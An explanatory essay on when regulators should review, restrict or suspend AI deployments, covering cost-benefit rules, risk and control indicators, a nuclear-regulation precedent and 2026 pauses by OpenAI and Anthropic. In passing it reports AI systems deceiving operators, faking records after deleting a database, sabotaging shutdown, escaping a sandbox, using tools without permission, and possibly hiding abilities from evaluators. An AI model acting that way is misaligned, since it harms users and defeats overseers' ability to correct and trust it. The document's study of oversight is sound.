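Once a regulator has flagged the 500 riskiest of its 10,000 deployments, it can review them by gathering more evidence, or take remedial action by repairing, restricting, suspending or withdrawing them. If nobody intervenes, 30 of the 500 will have a serious incident this year, so the average risk is 6%. Whether that justifies a suspension depends on how the harm from an incident compares with the harm from a suspension.

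### The decision rule

The regulator should act when the expected harm averted exceeds the cost of acting:

risk × loss per incident × share of incidents the action prevents > cost of the action

Suppose an incident costs $10 million, and that suspending the deployment costs $1 million, mostly in lost business, and always prevents the incident. Suspending a deployment with a 6% risk prevents 0.06 × $10 million = $600,000 of expected harm, which is less than the suspension costs. The break-even risk is $1 million / $10 million, or 10%.

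A review costs $50,000. Suppose it finds a specific fault in 100 of the 500 deployments, such as a password that lets an agent delete its own backups, and that all 30 future incidents occur in those 100.

| Policy | Cost | Harm averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspend all 500 | $500 million | $300 million | −$200 million |
| Review all 500 and suspend the 100 with the fault | $125 million | $300 million | $175 million |

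The review pays because it splits 500 deployments with an average risk of 6% into 100 with a 30% risk and 400 with none, and the break-even risk lies between zero and 30%. If the review couldn't change the regulator's decision, it would be a waste of money. Before subtracting the cost of the review, the last policy would have a net benefit of $200 million, so the review would be worth up to $400,000 per deployment.

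The review doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. If the 100 faulty deployments included only 20 of the 30 future incidents, the net benefit would still be $75 million. The review may also reveal a cheaper remedy. If operators could fix the fault for $200,000 per deployment, reviewing all 500 and repairing 100 would cost $45 million instead of $125 million.

A higher score can justify suspension without a review, but a review may still be better. The 100 deployments with the highest scores have a 12% risk of an incident, so suspending them all would cost $100 million and avert $120 million in harm. If reviews found the fault in 40 of them, including all 12 that would have incidents, the regulator could suspend only those 40 and avert the same harm for $45 million, including the cost of the reviews.

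At these prices, the regulator should leave the other 9,500 deployments alone. Each has a risk of about 0.2%, or $21,000 of expected harm, so even a perfect review would cost more than it could save.

### When an incident costs $1 billion

If each incident costs $1 billion instead, the break-even risk for a suspension falls to 0.1%. Even the unflagged deployments exceed that, at about 0.2% (20 incidents in 9,500). Under the rule, the regulator should now suspend all 10,000 deployments, at a cost of $10 billion, to avert $50 billion of harm. The regulator can then use the ranking only to decide which to suspend first.

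Relying on a review also becomes more dangerous. For the 500 flagged deployments, reviewing first saves $375 million compared with suspending them all. But each of the 30 future incidents that the review misses costs $1 billion. The review would have to catch nearly 99% of the incidents to be the better choice.

The regulator could instead suspend all 500 deployments first and release those that pass review. If the review takes a month, suspending the 400 deployments that turn out to have no fault adds about $33 million in costs. Letting all 500 run for that month would lead to 2.5 incidents on average, or $2.5 billion of harm. The review would still have to be very good, because a deployment is only worth releasing if its remaining risk is below 0.1%.

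However, the 0.2% risk for unflagged deployments is an average, and a chatbot that recommends recipes probably has no way to cause a $1 billion loss. If only 500 of the 9,500 could cause one, those 500 have a 4% risk and the other 9,000 have none. The regulator could then save $9 billion in needless suspensions by checking what each deployment can do. Suspending everything would also raise the cost per suspension, because companies that lost one AI tool couldn't switch to another as they normally can.

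The regulator doesn't know the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. If none of 10,000 deployments causes one in a year, the true risk per deployment could still be as high as about 0.03% (the upper 95% limit). With a loss of $10 billion, suspending a deployment breaks even at a risk of 0.01%, so the regulator can't tell from the clean record whether to suspend all the deployments or none of them.

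Anyone can justify stopping any system by assuming a large enough loss. A regulator therefore needs evidence of how the particular system could cause such a loss, such as results from a test of dangerous capabilities or an escape from a test environment. The regulator also needs to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that can't be determined from any ranking.

### Acting before the review is finished

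A regulator that waits for a review risks an incident in the meantime. It should act first if

chance of an incident before the review ends × loss per incident > cost of acting in the meantime

If a review lasts three months and incidents are spread evenly over the year, a flagged deployment has a 1.5% chance of an incident during the review. With the original $10 million loss, the expected harm is $150,000. Suspending the deployment for those three months costs $250,000, so the regulator should wait. Four conditions could reverse this conclusion.

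One reason to take remedial action is that the indicator measures the hazard itself. High training compute makes an incident somewhat more likely, but an agent using a password nobody gave it has already gone beyond its permissions. In the example, any evidence that raises the risk over the next three months above 2.5% would justify a suspension. A direct measurement can still be wrong, for example if someone authorised the password but forgot to record it.

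Irreversible harm is another reason to act early, because nobody can repair it or learn from it in time. But the size of the harm also matters. For example, permanently losing an unimportant file wouldn't justify a suspension.

Some actions are easy to undo. If removing an agent's write access for three months cost $40,000 and prevented the incident, the regulator should do it for all 500 deployments before reviewing any of them. But an operator that goes bankrupt during a suspension can't easily restart, so the regulator should include the risk of bankruptcy in the cost of a suspension.

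Finally, the review might come too late. If a newly published flaw concentrated all of a deployment's 6% risk in the next three months, the expected harm during the review would be $600,000, more than the $250,000 cost of suspending the deployment.

None of these conditions is enough alone. For example, the prospect of a late review doesn't justify suspending a system that could do only trivial damage. But together they can justify action, as in the alert on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's agents had taken control of an internal software service. The alert concerned unauthorised access that was already happening, and OpenAI could have paused the test and restarted it later. A break-in at another company would be hard to reverse, and agents can work faster than investigators. The rule favoured a pause even without hindsight, but the staff on call let the test continue.

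OpenAI has since changed its procedure. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Such a rule can be worthwhile even if most alerts are false. If one alert in 100 comes before a $10 million incident and each pause costs $10,000, then 100 pauses cost $1 million and prevent a $10 million loss. The benefit depends largely on whether the pause happens. In September, Fortune (2026) described it as automatic, but according to OpenAI's own account, it is up to staff, who could make the same mistake again.

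### The case for precaution

The calculations so far treat risk estimates as correct. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and developers should prevent intolerable harm instead of adding safeguards after it occurs. It recommends including a margin of safety in thresholds and setting "good, not perfect" ones now instead of waiting for better data.

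Allowing a margin for error in risk estimates costs money when the estimates are right. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, a cautious regulator might lower its threshold for suspension from the break-even risk of 10% to 5% and suspend all 500 flagged deployments. If their true risk is 12%, this averts $600 million in expected harm at a cost of $500 million. If it is 6%, as estimated, the suspensions cost $200 million more than the expected harm they avert.

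Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* why the margin may be justified in AI. Older industries such as aviation became safer by learning from accidents, but some AI accidents could be global or irreversible. Capabilities may also improve before safeguards are ready, models might hide dangerous abilities from evaluators, and competition pushes developers to move fast.

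These are good reasons to act on weak evidence when the potential loss is enormous, but they don't apply to most of the regulator's 10,000 deployments. If a hiring tool rejects good applicants, the operator can correct the tool and compensate the applicants, and the regulator can learn from the case.

### False alarms

Too many false alarms can make a warning system less protective. The Epic Sepsis Model, the hospital model described earlier, missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of patients. If 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the model would raise 180 alerts, of which 23 would be correct and 157 false.

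If a hospital lowered the threshold to miss fewer patients, it could end up treating fewer. If it then had 400 alerts, 35 of them correct, and alert fatigue led staff to respond to half of alerts instead of nine in ten, they would treat about 18 patients with sepsis, down from 21 at the higher threshold.

Fatigue is not inevitable. Liu and colleagues also describe one sepsis system that led to more treatment and another that seems to have reduced deaths, although the evidence on deaths comes from a before-and-after comparison.

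OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that monitoring of the company's model Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work unrelated to security. When this happens in ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. Too many of these requests could lead users to approve them unread. When software connects to the model directly, the monitoring stops the task instead, which avoids the risk of unread approvals but makes every false alarm more disruptive.

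Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring uses about 20% as much as the model activity it checks.

### Costs to others and fairness to operators

Suspending an AI system can also block its beneficial uses. In June 2026, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the US government to lift a ban that had cut off customers' access to an Anthropic model. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they argued that defenders needed the model to find and fix security flaws, and that no real risk justified the ban.

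The executives' companies had an interest in using the model, so their view of the risk isn't independent. But the cost they describe belongs in the calculation. If a deployment has a 5% chance of stopping a $10 million attack, suspending it adds $500,000 in expected cost and raises the break-even risk from 10% to 15%.

Suspending all 500 flagged deployments would also be unfair to the 470 operators whose systems would never have caused an incident. Courts that use risk scores to decide whether to jail people before trial face a more serious version of this problem. The law presumes these defendants innocent, so Liu and colleagues argue that courts should detain only those at the greatest risk of missing their trial or committing another crime.

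A review treats operators more fairly than a suspension based only on a score, even though a company's claim to keep its chatbot running is much weaker than a person's claim to liberty. The review gives each of the 100 faulty operators a specific finding to dispute or fix, while the score shows only that their deployments resemble others that had incidents.

Officials can also use scores to lift restrictions. New Jersey moved from judges' discretion to an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, and pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. Liu and colleagues caution that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms.

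### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

So far, the regulator has used one score and one threshold. In a graded system, the regulator also considers how well an operator controls the risk. Campos and colleagues propose pairing key risk indicators (KRIs) with key control indicators (KCIs). A KRI, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, signals a rise in risk when it crosses a preset threshold. A KCI, such as how often safeguards block attempts to misuse the model, measures whether the safeguards are strong enough for that level of risk.

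Each pair is an if-then rule. In one fictional example, if a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, its developer must protect it from theft at security level 3. The rule is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. That limit is the risk tolerance, the highest level of risk the developer may accept.

Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. In a simple case, a model has a yearly risk R without safeguards and the tolerance is T. The safeguards must then prevent a share of incidents of at least

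1 − T/R

If a model has a 10% chance a year of enabling a $500 million attack and the tolerance is 1%, its safeguards must stop 90% of such attacks. If a more capable model has a 25% chance, its safeguards must stop 96%. A developer whose best safeguards stop only 90% can't run the second model within the tolerance. Campos and colleagues would pause development until the safeguards improve.

A regulator could apply the same idea to coding agents, using write access to a production database as the KRI. An agent with that access would score high enough to trigger a review, in which inspectors check that a confirmation step stops at least 95% of test deletions and that the agent can't reach the backups. If either safeguard was missing, the remedial action would be to suspend the operator's write access until it passed the review.

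Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as in aviation, where the US standard for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. They acknowledge that AI developers can't yet reliably convert a test score into a probability of harm, so a precise AI threshold can still be based on a guess.

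### What developers have committed to

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based largely on this approach. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The frameworks were especially vague about numbers. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for quantitative KRI thresholds, often because they left phrases such as "meaningful uplift" undefined. None set a measurable target for the safeguards on a released model, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

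OpenAI had one of the more precise key risk indicators (KRIs) for AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold was an improvement equal to that between two successive OpenAI models, made in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

Commitments to stop were also weak, with the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, at 50%. OpenAI promised to halt development at its "Critical" capability level but didn't mention withdrawing models already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

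These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also apply to the 2025 versions of documents that companies often revise. The assessors' organisation, SaferAI, devised the approach behind the criteria, so a low score partly reflects a company's choice of a different approach. But the lack of numbers is a problem under any approach, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has exceeded its limits if it hasn't defined them.

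### A precedent from nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced a graded system for power plants in 2000. It combines indicators that plants report with findings from NRC inspectors, and gives each indicator and finding a colour. One indicator is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which turns from green to white above three.

For inspection findings, the colour generally reflects how much a problem adds to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red more than that. An "action matrix" then sets the response, which in simplified form is:

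| Results | NRC response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections |
| One or two white | An extra inspection, to check that the operator has found and fixed the cause |
| One yellow, or several white in the same area of safety | A broader inspection |
| One red, or serious problems that recur or affect several areas | An inspection of the whole plant, and possibly orders |
| Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

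Worse results mostly lead to more inspection, and only those in the last row lead to a ban on operating. Operators also know in advance what each result will trigger, which makes it harder for the regulator to treat them arbitrarily or to ignore a bad result.

The matrix can trigger a response only to problems that someone has measured. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid, even though the plant's indicators had been green.

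An AI regulator could copy the NRC's graded responses more easily than its colours. The NRC can estimate how much a broken valve adds to the risk because engineers have detailed models of each plant and decades of data on how its parts fail. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for an AI agent that ignores an instruction. AI systems can also change within weeks, so a regulator that waits for several bad results before responding strongly could be too slow.

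### Indicators and indications of loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that has gone beyond its limits. Nobody has data on how often this happens at a large scale, so *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks.

The method separates indicators from indications. An indicator is a behaviour that would be a warning sign if it occurred, such as deceiving operators or resisting shutdown. An indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. For example, there was an indication of deception in 2025, when a coding assistant deleted a company's database, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide this, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

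The distinction between indicators and indications helps separate review from remedial action. A list of indicators helps an evaluator decide what to test for, but it doesn't justify restricting a system that has shown none of them. An indication is much stronger evidence because it measures the hazard itself.

In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and clearer instructions made such sabotage less common in some models. This result is a good reason to test similar models and keep the shutdown mechanism out of their reach, but it doesn't establish that they would resist shutdown as often in ordinary use.

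Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine indications into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the indications appear only in research. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in actual use, and at level 3, incidents recur across different deployments. Measurable harm appears at level 4, and at level 5 people can no longer correct the system.

They warn that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that at the highest levels people may not have time to contain them. This is an argument for restricting systems at level 2 or 3. But the levels describe the overall situation and don't identify which system to restrict. Like raw incident counts, the levels can also rise because of wider use or better monitoring.

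### What triggered the decisions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions in 2026 to pause or restrict their own work. The main ones were:

| Decision | Trigger | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Incident (Hugging Face) | Each kind of work resumed once it met new controls |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules, 7 August | Test results | The same, with much work still paused on 18 August |
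| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks | Incident and test results | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI holds back its largest training run | Incident and test results | New safety requirements, met by 28 August |
| OpenAI limits access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, 1 September | Test results | Open-ended, with wider access planned for defenders |
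| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Test results | No release by early October |
| Anthropic halts outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability, July | Incidents | New safeguards, in place by 31 August |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Incidents | Most resumed after several weeks, and some awaited review or better monitoring |

In each of these decisions, the companies acted on tests of what a model could do or on what models had already done. Both are more direct evidence of the hazard than training compute or a count of past incidents. None of the decisions followed a score that combined several indicators.

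OpenAI's decision of 7 August is the clearest case of acting before a review was complete. Its Preparedness Framework defines a model as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra and was pausing any Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

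OpenAI didn't confirm that Astra was Critical until 1 September, after the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer hosting it. If the company had waited for this result, the insecure work could have continued for another 25 days. Several of the conditions for acting early were met. The tests measured a dangerous ability directly, a cyberattack could be hard to reverse, and OpenAI could resume the work later, although it described the delays as costly.

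The trigger for the two-week pause in training is less clear. OpenAI's announcement cites both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to an August article in Fortune (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the attack or the evidence alone would have led to the pause.

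### Why OpenAI released one model and shelved another

OpenAI found that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold but released it because the company judged its safeguards sufficient. In KRI and KCI terms, the model crossed the risk threshold but met the control requirements. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

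*Path to Astra* does not state what refusal rate OpenAI required, so outsiders can't tell whether the model passed with 91.5%. Astra's perfect result on the second test is encouraging, but that test was modelled on the last incident and may not predict future ones.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

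That strength may have contributed to the failure. According to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), OpenAI designed the model to keep going when it met an obstacle, and in tests it sometimes tried to use tools without permission. Developers should therefore repeat the safety tests on each new version rather than assume it is as safe as the last. OpenAI may still use the underlying model for further training, so shelving this version doesn't remove whatever caused the problem.

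### When incidents have to be the trigger

Anthropic's models reached real systems in three incidents during security tests. The company then halted tests with possible internet access while it reviewed how it ran them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic resumed outside testing after adding safeguards.

Waiting for a bad test result would not have worked here, because Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour so far from what its developers intended. It has since added a test in which a hacking task has no permitted solution and the environment is deliberately misconfigured. Incidents are a poor first trigger for action because someone has to be harmed before the regulator responds, but a regulator still needs them for the dangers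 that tests miss.

Anthropic ended its pause in training in stages. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that most training resumed with a new monitoring tool, designed so that training would not teach models to evade it. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them or install a better version of the tool. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that these environments remained paused.

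Ending a pause in stages lets safe work resume before the most dangerous work. But in all these cases, the company whose work was delayed also decided when its safeguards were good enough to end the pause. An outside regulator could require a specific test result before work resumed, and have someone other than the developer run the test. The Citizen reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but so far that is a review and not an order to change anything.
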